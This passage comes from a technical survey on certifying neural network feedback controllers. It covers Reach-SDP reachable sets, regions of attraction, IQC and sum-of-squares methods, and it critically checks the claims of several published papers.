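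They also certified a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, trained to have small derivatives. A Lipschitz bound $L$ that holds within radius $\epsilon$ certifies a radius of at most $\min(\epsilon,\, m/(\sqrt2 L))$, so they tried values of $\epsilon$ from $1/2$ down to $1/256$. The average certified radius was 6.14 times what the product of norms gave. Any global SDP bound would have given part of that gain, and they do not separate that part from the gain due to using a local bound. The caution about ELU slopes applies here too.

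A tight local Lipschitz constant can still give a poor certificate, because it limits how far the output moves but not in which direction. With scores $(10x + 1,\ 10x)$, the first class always scores higher, yet $L = 10\sqrt2$ and $m = 1$ certify a radius of only $0.05$. Replacing the last weight matrix with the difference of two of its rows allows the difference between the two scores to be bounded directly. In this example the difference is constant, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. As with DeepSDP, each wrong class then needs its own bound.

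## Reachable sets of feedback loops with Reach-SDP

A safety requirement for a feedback loop usually covers many time steps. *Reach-SDP* handles this by solving a version of the DeepSDP inequality at every step. The plant is linear but may vary with time:

$$x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B_t u_t + c_t .$$

The vector $c_t$ is a known input, such as gravity. A ReLU network $\pi$ computes the command $\pi(x_t)$, and the actuators clip each entry to its limits in $[\underline u_t, \bar u_t]$ to produce $u_t$.

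Let $\mathcal R_t$ be the reachable set at step $t$ from an initial set $\mathcal X_0$. The reach-avoid problem is to prove that

$$\mathcal R_N \subseteq \mathcal G, \qquad \mathcal R_t \cap \mathcal D_t = \emptyset \quad \text{for } t = 0, \dots, N,$$

where $\mathcal G$ is a goal set and the $\mathcal D_t$ are unsafe sets. Computing $\mathcal R_t$ exactly is generally intractable, so Reach-SDP computes larger sets $\bar{\mathcal R}_t$ and checks the same two conditions on them. A successful check covers the sampling instants up to step $N$, but not the motion between them or anything later.

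### Clipping as two more layers

Clipping is a nonlinear operation, but two ReLUs per command reproduce it exactly:

$$p = \underline u + \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x) - \underline u), \qquad u = \bar u - \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar u - p) .$$

The first equation computes $\max(\pi(x), \underline u)$ and the second computes $\min(p, \bar u)$. With limits of $-1$ and 1, a network output of $1.7$ gives $p = 1.7$ and $u = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.7) = 1$. The clipped controller is therefore a ReLU network with two extra layers, and the constraints from the earlier sections apply to it unchanged.

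Khalife and colleagues instead use only one nonlinearity per command, describing clipping to $[-1, 1]$ directly with five quadratic constraints that hold for unclipped values between $-5$ and $5$. In a car-suspension example without a neural network, these constraints gave a smaller invariant ellipsoid than a sector bound did. They did not compare their method with the two-ReLU version.

### The inequality for one step

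For a controller with one hidden layer, let $z = (x, w, p, u, 1)$. The next state is a linear function of this vector:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x^+ \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = E_{\rm out}\, z, \qquad E_{\rm out} = \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 & 0 & B & c \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The rest follows DeepSDP. If $P$ describes the current set of states, $Q$ the neurons (including the clipping layers) and $S$ a candidate enclosure of the next states, the LMI is

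$$M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) + E_{\rm out}^\top S\, E_{\rm out} \preceq 0 .$$

By the same argument as before, a solution proves that the enclosure contains $x^+$ for every $x$ in the current set. For a half-space $a^\top x^+ \le d$, the third quadratic form equals $2(a^\top A x + a^\top B u + a^\top c - d)$. Since $x$ and $u$ appear in the same inequality, the proof can use how the command $u$ depends on the state $x$.

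A simpler method would bound the commands first and then add the range of $Bu$ to the range of $Ax$. Take $x^+ = x + u$ with $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $x \in [-1, 3]$, leaving out the clipping. The command lies in $[-3, 0]$, so adding ranges gives $x^+ \in [-4, 3]$. But $x^+$ is actually $\min(x, 0)$, which lies in $[-1, 0]$. The joint inequality finds this interval exactly. Its upper end is the constraint $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge x$. For the lower end, let $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x = -x^+$, so that $q(q + x) = 0$. Then

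$$0 \le (2q + x - 1)^2 = 4q(q+x) + (1-x)^2 - 4q ,$$

so $4q \le (1 - x)^2$. The input constraint $x^2 \le 2x + 3$ makes the right-hand side at most 4, which proves $q \le 1$.

### The recursion and the choice of shape

Each enclosure becomes the input set of the next step, starting from $\bar{\mathcal R}_0 = \mathcal X_0$. If $\bar{\mathcal R}_t$ contains every reachable state at step $t$, the LMI guarantees that $\bar{\mathcal R}_{t+1}$ contains every reachable state at step $t+1$, so all the enclosures are valid by induction.

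As in DeepSDP, the enclosures can be ellipsoids or polytopes with preset facet directions. *Reach-SDP* reports that well-chosen directions can give very tight sets but are hard to find in higher dimensions. The number of facets also grows with the dimension, and each facet requires its own semidefinite program. A box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ facets, and adding the diagonal directions $\pm e_i \pm e_j$ raises this to $2n^2$, which is 8 for two states and 72 for six.

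Bounding the reachable set with an ellipsoid takes only one semidefinite program per step, but the ellipsoid may fit the set badly. For example, the smallest ellipsoid around a six-dimensional box has about 17 times the volume of the box.

### The double integrator and the quadrotor

The first experiment used a double integrator, a model of an object whose acceleration is the command:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} x_t + \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} u_t, \qquad -1 \le u_t \le 1 .$$

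The states are position and velocity, and each step lasts one second. The controller is a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, trained on 2,420 examples from a model predictive controller, which picks each command by optimising the predicted motion over the next ten steps. Reach-SDP proved that every state in $[2.5, 3] \times [-0.25, 0.25]$ reaches the square $[-0.25, 0.25]^2$ in six steps, without the position leaving $[-5, 5]$ or the velocity leaving $[-1, 1]$. It used eight-sided polytopes with horizontal, vertical and diagonal facets. Six steps with eight facets each require 48 semidefinite programs, and the LMI in each program has 20 rows.

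The second experiment used a quadrotor with three positions and three velocities as states. Its horizontal acceleration depends on the tangents of the pitch and roll angles, so using these tangents and the thrust as the commands made the plant linear. The controller had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and was trained on 4,531 samples of a nonlinear model predictive controller. The initial set was a small ellipsoid centred at position $(4.7, 4.7, 3)$, with velocity $0.95$ along the first axis and zero along the others. The goal was to verify, with ellipsoidal enclosures, that the quadrotor reaches the box $[3.7, 4.1] \times [2.5, 3.5] \times [1.2, 2.6]$ in one second, or ten steps. The LMI has 77 rows, plus six for the Schur complement that makes the ellipsoid problem linear.

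*Reach-SDP* reports verifying the quadrotor's whole reach-avoid requirement, but the requirement as printed is impossible to meet. It limits every velocity to between $-1$ and $1$, so the second position coordinate can fall by at most 1 in one second, from $4.7$ to $3.7$, while the goal requires $3.5$ or less. Tilting to the 20-degree limit for the whole second would move the vehicle by about $1.8$, far enough to reach the goal, but its speed would rise to about $3.6$. The result can therefore hold only for the position limits and the goal, and the paper's plots show only positions.

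### How error accumulates

The relaxation of the neurons adds some error at every step. A second error comes from the shape of the enclosure, and it can persist even when the relaxation is exact. To isolate it, take the double integrator with the controller $u = -x_1 - 1.5x_2$ and the initial square $[-0.25, 0.25]^2$. The command never reaches its limits, so the loop is linear:

$$x^+ = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ -1 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix} x .$$

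The square of this matrix is zero, so every state reaches the origin in two steps. After one step, the reachable set is a line segment from $(0.1875, -0.375)$ to $(-0.1875, 0.375)$. The smallest box around the segment also contains $(0.1875, 0.375)$, which the loop cannot reach. The next step moves this point to $(0.1875, -0.375)$, a corner of the same box, so the box never shrinks.

| Largest velocity allowed by the enclosure | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
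|---|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Box | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Eight facets, as in the first experiment | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.094 |
| Separate boxes for 16 equal parts of the initial square | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The box bounds each state separately, so it loses the relation $x_1 = -\tfrac12 x_2$ that makes the states cancel at the next step. Two more facets, with normals $\pm(1, \tfrac12)$, would keep this relation and make the second step exact. With a trained network, the useful facet directions change from step to step and are hard to guess.

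The relaxation error and the shape error also reinforce each other. A larger enclosure widens the neurons' pre-activation intervals, so more ReLUs could be either active or inactive, which loosens the next bound.

In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) measured the growth on a double integrator whose controller had two hidden layers of five neurons. They reimplemented Reach-SDP with rectangles and divided each rectangle's area by that of the smallest rectangle around sampled states. The error, defined as this ratio minus 1, grew with the number of steps and reached 206 in a five-step run. Using rectangles may have caused part of this error, since the original experiment used eight facets. Samples can also miss reachable states, so the true error may be smaller.

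Splitting the initial set into 16 cells and following each one separately cut the error to 19.35 but raised the running time from 20 to 347 seconds. Each cell gives narrower intervals for the neurons, and the union of many small boxes can fit a slanted or curved set. But the computation grows quickly with dimension, because four divisions per axis make 16 cells in two dimensions and 4,096 in six. Khalife and colleagues instead split an input set recursively, only where the proof fails. They used this to verify networks for aircraft collision avoidance, though without a plant in the loop.

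### Several steps in one program

The shape error disappears if the analyst does not enclose the intermediate states. Substituting $x_1 = A_0x_0 + B_0u_0 + c_0$ into the second copy of the controller combines two steps into a single larger network. In the linear example above, this gives the exact answer after two steps.

*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) compares this one-shot approach with recursion. It proves that one-shot bounds are at least as tight for any verifier that optimises over a separate set of constraints for each layer. Mixed-integer programs, linear programs and backward linear bounds all have this form. Any point that satisfies all the constraints of the unrolled network also satisfies those of the recursion, so the recursion searches a set at least as large. The result does not extend to forward propagation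 of linear bounds, which gave looser boxes in one shot than by recursion on a network that imitates a two-state oscillator.

Their theorem does not cover semidefinite relaxations, where one matrix links all the layers, and its conclusion can fail for them, as a small loop shows. Let $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ with $u_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_t)$ and $x_0 \in [-1, 1]$. The next state is $x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$, which is never negative, so the second command $u_1$ is always zero. The recursion proves this by first proving $x_1 \in [0, 1]$, which makes the neuron inactive at the second step.

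The one-shot relaxation only requires the constraints to hold on average (see the section on the S-procedure). Let $(x_0, u_0, x_1, u_1)$ be $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0, -1, 1)$ with equal probability. The second case is impossible because $u_0$ should be 1. But all the ReLU conditions for single neurons hold on average, so without coupling between neurons the relaxation allows an average $u_1$ of $\tfrac12$. Plain interval propagation does not help, because it treats $x_0$ and $u_0$ as independent and gives $x_1 \in [-1, 2]$.

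To fix this, one can run the recursion first and add its enclosures and neuron intervals to the one-shot program as redundant constraints. Any solution of the larger relaxation also satisfies each single-step relaxation, so the combined bound is never looser than the recursive one.

Unrolling the loop makes the program much larger. The matrix would grow from 20 rows to 105 for six steps of the double integrator, and from 77 to 707 for ten steps of the quadrotor. Everett and colleagues found that even with recursion, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds when the controller had ten hidden layers of five neurons.

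Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off with linear programming, on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that imitates a controlled cart-pole. Bounding eight steps took 161.3 seconds in one shot and 3.1 seconds by recursion. The recursive boxes were too large to be useful by the eighth step, while the one-shot boxes remained informative for 30 steps. They recommend unrolling as many steps as time and memory allow.

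Scale is still the main obstacle in newer work that does not use quadratic constraints. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls it the key challenge of multi-step analysis. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes exact sets whose complexity grows with the number of undecided ReLUs over all time steps. To limit this growth, it ranks these neurons, keeps an exact description of the highest-ranked ones and uses triangle relaxations for the rest.

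### Disturbances and random states

Everett and colleagues point out that Reach-SDP does not account for noise. A bounded disturbance $\omega$ in the plant is easy to add as another entry of $z$ with its own box constraint, and $E_{\rm out}$ gains an identity block that adds it to $x^+$. For a polytope, each facet moves outwards by the largest value of $a^\top\omega$. Sensor noise $\nu$ enters through the first layer's pre-activations, because the network receives $x + \nu$ while the plant still acts on $x$.

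Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, assumes that only the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the state are known. He measures safety by the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, and the guarantee holds for every distribution with that mean and covariance. For an $n$-dimensional state, the squared distance $(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ has average $n$, so its average over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ is at most $n/\varepsilon$. This gives an initial ellipsoid with $r = n/\varepsilon$, the same value that Chebyshev's inequality gives.

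For every possible state, the LMI then bounds the loss at the next state by a multiple of the loss at the current state, so averages over the worst cases obey the same bound. This guarantee is stronger than one that the state lies in the ellipsoid with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, because it also limits how far outside the worst cases lie on average. Because those cases lie outside the ellipsoid, the proof must use activation constraints that hold everywhere, rather than ones based on intervals computed inside it. Kishida applied the method to one step of a loop with two state variables.

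### Nonlinear plants

The quadrotor's nonlinear terms depended only on the commands, which avoided the problem of a nonlinear plant. A nonlinear term that depends on the state needs its own constraint. For example, a pendulum's $\sin\theta$ term satisfies the sector bound $[0.90, 1]$ while $|\theta| \le \pi/4$, so the LMI can include it as one more neuron. Khalife and colleagues note that their computer-generated constraints can also describe such terms if the variable stays in a known interval. One must then use the reachable sets to verify at each step that the variable stays in that interval.

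Another option is to train a second network to imitate the nonlinear part of the plant. Chen and colleagues modelled a cart-pole this way, adding a $\tanh$ network with 50 hidden neurons to a linear model, and analysed the combined model with linear bounds. Quadratic constraints could also describe these neurons. With either method, the proof applies to the learned model, and it extends to the real machine only if the analyst can bound the model's error and include it as a disturbance.

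### Working backwards from a set

Forward reachable sets can fail to certify safety when trajectories pass an obstacle on both sides, because a convex set that contains both groups may also cover the obstacle. Backward analysis instead starts from the unsafe set $\mathcal D$ and encloses all the states that could enter it. In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) used this approach, without quadratic constraints, to certify a ground robot's collision avoidance where forward analysis failed. They stress that one cannot simply run the loop in reverse, because networks are generally not invertible.

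The one-step LMI does not need an inverse either. Let $P_{\mathcal D}$ describe $\mathcal D$, and let $P$ describe a bounded region of states to search. To bound $a^\top x$ over the states that enter $\mathcal D$ at the next step, one can require

$$M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) + E_{\rm out}^\top P_{\mathcal D} E_{\rm out} + E_{\rm in}^\top \begin{bmatrix} 0 & a \\ a^\top & -2d \end{bmatrix} E_{\rm in} \preceq 0 ,$$

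where $E_{\rm in}$ extracts $(x, 1)$ from $z$. The first three forms are nonnegative at every such state, so $a^\top x \le d$. If the resulting half-spaces exclude the whole initial set, no trajectory enters $\mathcal D$ in one step. Repeating the calculation covers more steps, with the same accumulation of error.

Guaranteeing that states reach a goal requires an inner approximation instead, a set containing only states that do arrive. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Backward Reachability using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, compute one for polynomial plants with disturbances of bounded energy. They look for a function $V(t, x)$ that can increase by at most the energy of the disturbance, and whose level set at the final time lies inside the target. They describe the uncertain parts, such as actuator errors and time delays, with IQCs that hold over every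 finite interval. The search is not convex, so they alternate between improving $V$ and improving the controller. The method designs its own polynomial controller, so it does not certify an already trained network.

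## Regions of attraction and invariant sets

Reachable sets cover a fixed number of steps, but a proof that a closed loop converges to its equilibrium must cover all future time. With most neural network controllers, the loop converges only from some starting states, which form the region of attraction. A certificate provides an inner approximation of this region.

### One neuron

The loop $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) - \tanh(x(k))$ converges to the origin only from states with $|x| < 4.9995$. The global sector $[0,1]$ for $\tanh$ also contains the zero function, which gives the unstable loop $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k)$, so a proof needs a tighter sector that holds locally.

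While $|x| \le \bar x$, the neuron satisfies the local sector $[\alpha, 1]$ with $\alpha = \tanh(\bar x)/\bar x$. Take $V(x) = x^2$ and a multiplier of 2.5. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the sum of the change in $V$ and the weighted constraint is

$$(1.2x - w)^2 - x^2 + 2.5\,(w - 0.2x)(x - w) = -1.5\,(w - 0.2x)^2 ,$$

which is never positive but vanishes along the line $w = 0.2x$. With any $\alpha$ above 0.2 and up to 1, the same multiplier makes the sum negative at every nonzero pair $(x, w)$. Since $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2 exactly when $\bar x < 4.9995$, these certificates together cover the whole region of attraction.

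### Two matrix inequalities

Yin and colleagues extend this argument to a linear plant $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$ with a multilayer controller. They look for an ellipsoid

$$\mathcal E = \{x : (x - x_*)^\top P (x - x_*) \le 1\}$$

around the equilibrium $x_*$. The analyst first assumes that each first-layer pre-activation stays within $\delta_i$ of its equilibrium value. Interval propagation turns this assumption into intervals for the later layers, and every neuron then gets an offset local sector $[\alpha_i, \beta_i]$.

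Write $\Delta x$, $\Delta u$, $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$ for deviations from equilibrium. The biases cancel, so $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are linear functions of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$. The first condition asks for $P \succ 0$ and multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

$$(A\Delta x + B\Delta u)^\top P (A\Delta x + B\Delta u) - \Delta x^\top P \Delta x + \sum_i 2\lambda_i (\Delta w_i - \alpha_i \Delta v_i)(\beta_i \Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) < 0$$

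for all $(\Delta x, \Delta w) \ne 0$. This is an LMI in $P$ and the $\lambda_i$, with one row per state and one per neuron. It proves that $V(x) = \Delta x^\top P \Delta x$ decreases as long as the sectors hold.

The second condition keeps the ellipsoid inside the region where they do hold. Over $\mathcal E$, the largest deviation of the first-layer pre-activation $i$ is $\sqrt{W_i P^{-1} W_i^\top}$, where $W_i$ is row $i$ of the first weight matrix. The Schur complement turns the requirement that this be at most $\delta_i$ into

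$$\begin{bmatrix} \delta_i^2 & W_i \\ W_i^\top & P \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

Without the second condition, the method would be unsound. Multiplying $P$ and all the $\lambda_i$ by the same small positive number preserves the first LMI but enlarges the ellipsoid. In the one-neuron loop, the method would then use a sector that holds for $|x| \le 3$ to wrongly certify an interval containing $x = 6$, from which the state grows without limit.

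The proof that the state stays in $\mathcal E$ uses sectors that hold only while the state is in $\mathcal E$. It avoids circularity because the sectors at step $k$ depend only on the state at step $k$. If $x(k)$ lies in $\mathcal E$, the second LMI puts every pre-activation in its interval at that step, so the sectors hold and the first LMI gives $V(x(k+1)) \le V(x(k)) \le 1$. Hence $x(k+1)$ also lies in $\mathcal E$, and by induction $\mathcal E$ is invariant. Because the first LMI is strict, $V$ also falls by at least a fixed multiple of $\|\Delta x\|^2$ at every step, so the state converges.

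### Choosing the interval width

The widths $\delta_i$ are fixed before solving the semidefinite program, because the sector bounds depend on them nonlinearly. Smaller widths tighten the sectors but confine the ellipsoid to a narrower region. Yin and colleagues suggest using one common width $\delta$, solving the program for each value on a grid and keeping the largest ellipsoid.

A second state added to the one-neuron loop makes the trade-off visible:

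$$x_1^+ = 1.2\,x_1 - \tanh(x_1) + x_2, \qquad x_2^+ = 0.5\,x_2 .$$

Let $V = p x_1^2 + q x_2^2$, and let $g = 1.2 - \alpha$ be the largest gain from $x_1$ to $x_1^+$ that the sector allows. Then $V$ decreases for every output in the sector exactly when $q(1 - g^2) > \tfrac43 p$. As $\delta$ approaches $4.9995$, $g$ approaches 1 and the ellipse becomes very thin in the $x_2$ direction. The table gives the limiting sizes.

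| Width $\delta$ | Lower slope $\alpha$ | Half-width in $x_2$ | Area of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.482 | 1.21 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 1.29 | 12.1 |
| 3.8 | 0.263 | 1.15 | 13.7 |
| 4.5 | 0.222 | 0.82 | 11.5 |
| 4.9 | 0.204 | 0.38 | 5.9 |

The best interval width is about 3.8. The widest feasible interval is much larger and gives almost no certified region.

### Uncertain plants and off-by-one constraints

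Real plants have parts that a linear model leaves out, such as a sine term, a delay or an actuator that responds imperfectly. Yin and colleagues collect these parts in an operator with input $p$ and output $q$, and describe it with an IQC. A stable linear filter with state $\psi$, starting from $\psi(0) = 0$, processes $p$ and $q$ and produces a signal $r$ with

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} r(k)^\top M\, r(k) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } N .$$

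The filter is used only in the proof. The Lyapunov function becomes a quadratic in the combined state $(x, \psi)$, and the first LMI has the additional term $r^\top M r$.

A single term of this sum can be negative, so $V$ may rise from one step to the next. But adding the inequality over steps 0 to $N$ still shows that $V$ at step $N+1$ is no larger than at step 0, provided that the sector bounds held at each of these steps. The induction therefore uses all steps so far instead of only the latest one. It proves convergence for plant states in the slice of the ellipsoid where $\psi = 0$, which is an ellipsoid with matrix $P_x$.

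The same machinery can tighten the description of the neurons. Suppose that the slopes of a neuron's activation function lie in $[m, L]$ on its interval and that its equilibrium is at zero. The off-by-one constraint from the section on multipliers then becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} \big(w(k) - m\,v(k)\big)\Big(\big[L\,v(k) - w(k)\big] - \big[L\,v(k-1) - w(k-1)\big]\Big) \ge 0 ,$$

where $v(-1) = w(-1) = 0$. A sector constraint would allow the neuron to behave like a different function at every step, and the off-by-one constraint rules out some of these changes.

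This adds one filter state per neuron. With a four-state plant, 64 neurons and no other filters, $P$ grows from 4 rows to 68, and its number of unknowns grows from 10 to 2,346.

### The pendulum and the vehicle

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two controllers they trained by reinforcement learning. Each has two layers of 32 $\tanh$ neurons and issues a command every 0.02 seconds.

The first example is an inverted pendulum of mass 0.15 kg and length 0.5 m, balanced with a torque of at most 0.7 Nm. The sine term is rewritten as $\theta$ minus the nonlinearity $\theta - \sin\theta$, which lies in the sector $[0, 0.087]$ and has slopes in $[0, 0.2548]$ while $|\theta| \le 0.73$. The torque limit is also described by a local sector. With $\delta = 0.1$ for the neurons, the program found an ellipsoid in which both the angle assumption and the neuron assumption hold.

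The paper's plot shows this ellipsoid among simulated trajectories but doesn't give its area. The angle assumption alone limits the ellipsoid to within 42 degrees of upright. The physical limit on recovery from rest is much larger, because gravity exceeds the available torque only beyond about 72 degrees.

The second controller keeps a car in its lane at 28 m/s. The four states are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and the rates of change of both. The steering angle saturates at 30 degrees, and an unknown linear system with gain up to 0.1 perturbs the steering. Training included curved roads, but the certificate applies to a straight one. With $\delta = 0.6$, the off-by-one constraints gave a clear improvement:

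| | Local sectors | Local sectors and off-by-one constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of $P_x$, which the solver minimises | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of $P_x^{-1}$ | $3.2 \times 10^5$ | $1.1 \times 10^6$ |
| Largest $\delta$ with a solution | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself as Yin and colleagues state. The certified volume therefore grew by a factor of about 1.85, not 3.4. The trace is only a convenient stand-in for size, since it changes if distance is measured in centimetres instead of metres.

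### An invariant box

Invariance can also be proved without a Lyapunov function, by enclosing all the states reachable from a box in one step and checking that the enclosure lies inside the box. By induction, trajectories that start in the box never leave it. The enclosure is computed from the one-step inequality in the previous section, with one semidefinite program per facet.

The original DeepSDP experiments include such a test for

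$$x^+ = 1.2 \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} x + \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{bmatrix} u, \qquad |u| \le 1 .$$

The controller has hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and learned to imitate a model predictive controller from its commands at 6,284 sampled states. The goal was to keep both state variables between $-5$ and 5. The largest box that DeepSDP certified as invariant has half-width 0.65.

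The certified box is small compared with the allowed range mainly because it is a square, and many trajectories that eventually converge leave a square for a few steps first. The relaxation has less effect. At the corner $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ of a box with half-width $\epsilon$, the next value of $x_1$ is $2.4\epsilon + u$. Keeping it at or below $\epsilon$ requires $u \le -1.4\epsilon$, and the command $u$ cannot go below $-1$, so no controller can make a box with half-width above $1/1.4 \approx 0.714$ invariant. The certified box has 83% of the area of the largest box this limit allows.

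An invariant box also gives a weaker guarantee than a Lyapunov function. Trajectories that start in the box stay there and so respect the state limits, but they could circle forever without converging.

### Positive systems

For some plants there is a much cheaper argument. Consider a continuous-time loop $\dot x = Ax + B\Phi(Cx)$ in which $B$ and $C$ have no negative entries and $\Phi$ is a network without biases. Suppose that for outputs $y = Cx$ in some range $0 \le y \le \bar y$, the network satisfies $\Sigma_1 y \le \Phi(y) \le \Sigma_2 y$, entry by entry. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* gives two conditions for exponential convergence of every trajectory that stays in this range:

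- The matrix $A + B\Sigma_1 C$ has no negative entries off its diagonal.
- The linear system with matrix $A + B\Sigma_2 C$ is stable.

The first condition keeps nonnegative states nonnegative, so $\dot x \le (A + B\Sigma_2 C)\,x$ and the loop never grows faster than the linear system with the upper gain. That linear system is stable, so there is a positive vector $v$ for which $v^\top x$ decreases. The largest constant gain is therefore the worst case, and Aizerman's conjecture, which is false in general, is true for these loops.

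The paper obtains $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ by propagating linear bounds through the network. At each weight matrix, multiplying by a positive weight keeps a lower bound a lower bound, while multiplying by a negative weight swaps the lower and upper bounds. At each neuron, the slopes of the local sector scale the bounds. This takes a few matrix products and does not require solving a semidefinite program.

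The test plant has two states and is unstable without control, with $C = (1, 1)$. The sector conditions hold up to $\bar y = 12.2$. The paper compares this method with a quadratic Lyapunov function and with an IQC baseline that follows Yin and colleagues:

| Method | Time | Region | Area with $x_1, x_2 \ge 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise sector bound | 0.0005 s | $x_1 + x_2 \le 5.12$ | 13 |
| Quadratic function, sampled boundary | 5.45 s | ellipse | 84 |
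| IQC | 1.03 s | ellipse | smallest in the paper's plot |

The areas of 13 and 84 can be calculated from the printed regions. The algorithm checks the decrease of $V$ only at sampled points on the ellipse's boundary, so the region with area 84 is not certified. The IQC ellipse also includes states with negative entries, which the positivity argument does not cover.

The formula behind the first row is not sound in general. It certifies all $x_0$ with $Cx_0 \le (v_m/v_M)\,\bar y$, where $v_m$ and $v_M$ are the smallest and largest entries of $v$. This is sound when $C$ is a row of ones, as in the example. But if $C = (1, 0)$, the condition ignores $x_2$, so it accepts states where $x_2$ is large enough to soon drive $x_1$ out of the range. Using the level sets of $v^\top x$ avoids this problem and gives a larger region. For the test plant, $v = (1, 2.4)$ works, and the triangle $x_1 + 2.4\,x_2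 \le 12.2$ has area 31, more than twice that of the published one, with no extra computation.

*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* extends the argument to constant delays of any length and to plant matrices known only within intervals. It reports that its method runs orders of magnitude faster than an IQC baseline and certifies cases in which the baseline failed. The method also allows biases, which it bounds by multiples of $y$. These bounds require $y$ to stay above some positive minimum, so with nonzero biases the sector does not cover the last part of the approach to zero.

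### What a quadratic function cannot capture

The sets $\{V \le c\}$ of a quadratic $V$ are ellipsoids centred at the equilibrium, and regions of attraction often have other shapes. Add a constant push of 0.5 to the one-neuron loop:

$$x^+ = 1.2\,x - \tanh(x) + 0.5 .$$

The stable equilibrium moves to about $0.79$, and the region of attraction becomes the interval from $-7.5$ to $2.42$. A quadratic certificate has to be symmetric about $0.79$, so it can cover at most the interval from $-0.84$ to $2.42$, about a third of the true region. Better constraints on the neuron cannot raise this limit.

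The region may also be unbounded, as it is for the two-state loop above. Every state of that loop has exactly one predecessor, and each step backwards doubles $x_2$. Tracing back from $(0, 1)$, which lies in the region, therefore gives states arbitrarily far away that all converge. An ellipse with an area of 13.7 contains almost none of them. *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (2026) constructs an example in which a semidefinite function, which is zero along some directions, recovers the exact region. The region's boundary in that example consists of the trajectories that converge to the neighbouring saddle points.

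Some loops are stable from every state and yet no quadratic function can prove it. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, study a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

$$\dot z_1 = z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = -z_1 - z_2 - z_1^3 + u .$$

For $V = a z_1^2 + 2b z_1 z_2 + c z_2^2$, the fourth-order part of $dV/dt$ is $-2b z_1^4 - 2c z_1^3 z_2$. This is positive along $z_2 = -K z_1$ with $K > b/c$, and far from the origin it exceeds all the other terms, including the ReLU network's command, which grows only linearly. A quadratic $V$ therefore cannot prove global stability. A quartic $V$ can include the spring's stored energy $\tfrac14 z_1^4$, whose derivative cancels the $z_1^3 z_2$ term. Newton and Papachristodoulou used a quartic $V$ to prove global stability for a controller with two layers of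 two ReLU neurons. With a linearised model and a sector bound on $z_1^3$, they could certify only a disc of radius 0.2.

Sum-of-squares programming replaces the quadratic $V$ and the constant multipliers with polynomials, and requires each expression that must be nonnegative to be a sum of squared polynomials. Finding these polynomials is again a semidefinite program, but a much larger one. With two states and 64 neurons, a quadratic form needs a matrix with 66 rows, while a full quartic needs one with 2,278. In both papers on this method, the trained controllers have at most 25 hidden neurons.

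Newton and Papachristodoulou used a quartic $V$ on an inverted pendulum with $|\theta| \le 0.3$ and obtained a visibly larger region than the ellipsoids from Zames-Falb multipliers. The method of Yin and colleagues found no solution for the same problem. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the higher degree, because the ellipsoids came from a linearised pendulum and the quartic from one with the sine term bounded. For a polynomial plant with three states, however, a quadratic $V$ already came close to the true region.

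With a more general $V$, a decrease on a set does not prove stability unless $V$ has its minimum at the equilibrium or the set is invariant. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, illustrate this with the unstable loop $x^+ = 2x$ and the function $V(x) = \tfrac15(x^2 - 4)^2$. This $V$ is never negative, and it decreases at every step from a nonzero state with $|x| \le \tfrac12$, because it has a local maximum at the origin and the state moves away from the equilibrium.

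Detailleur and colleagues search for an invariant set described by a polynomial, requiring every state in the set to have its successor there too. Searching for the set and the multipliers together is not convex, so they alternate between two programs. The first enlarges the set while keeping its shape fixed, and the second changes the shape while keeping some of the multipliers fixed. The certified set never shrinks between rounds. They obtain the first set from the linearised loop, so the method doesn't require a guess about the region's shape.

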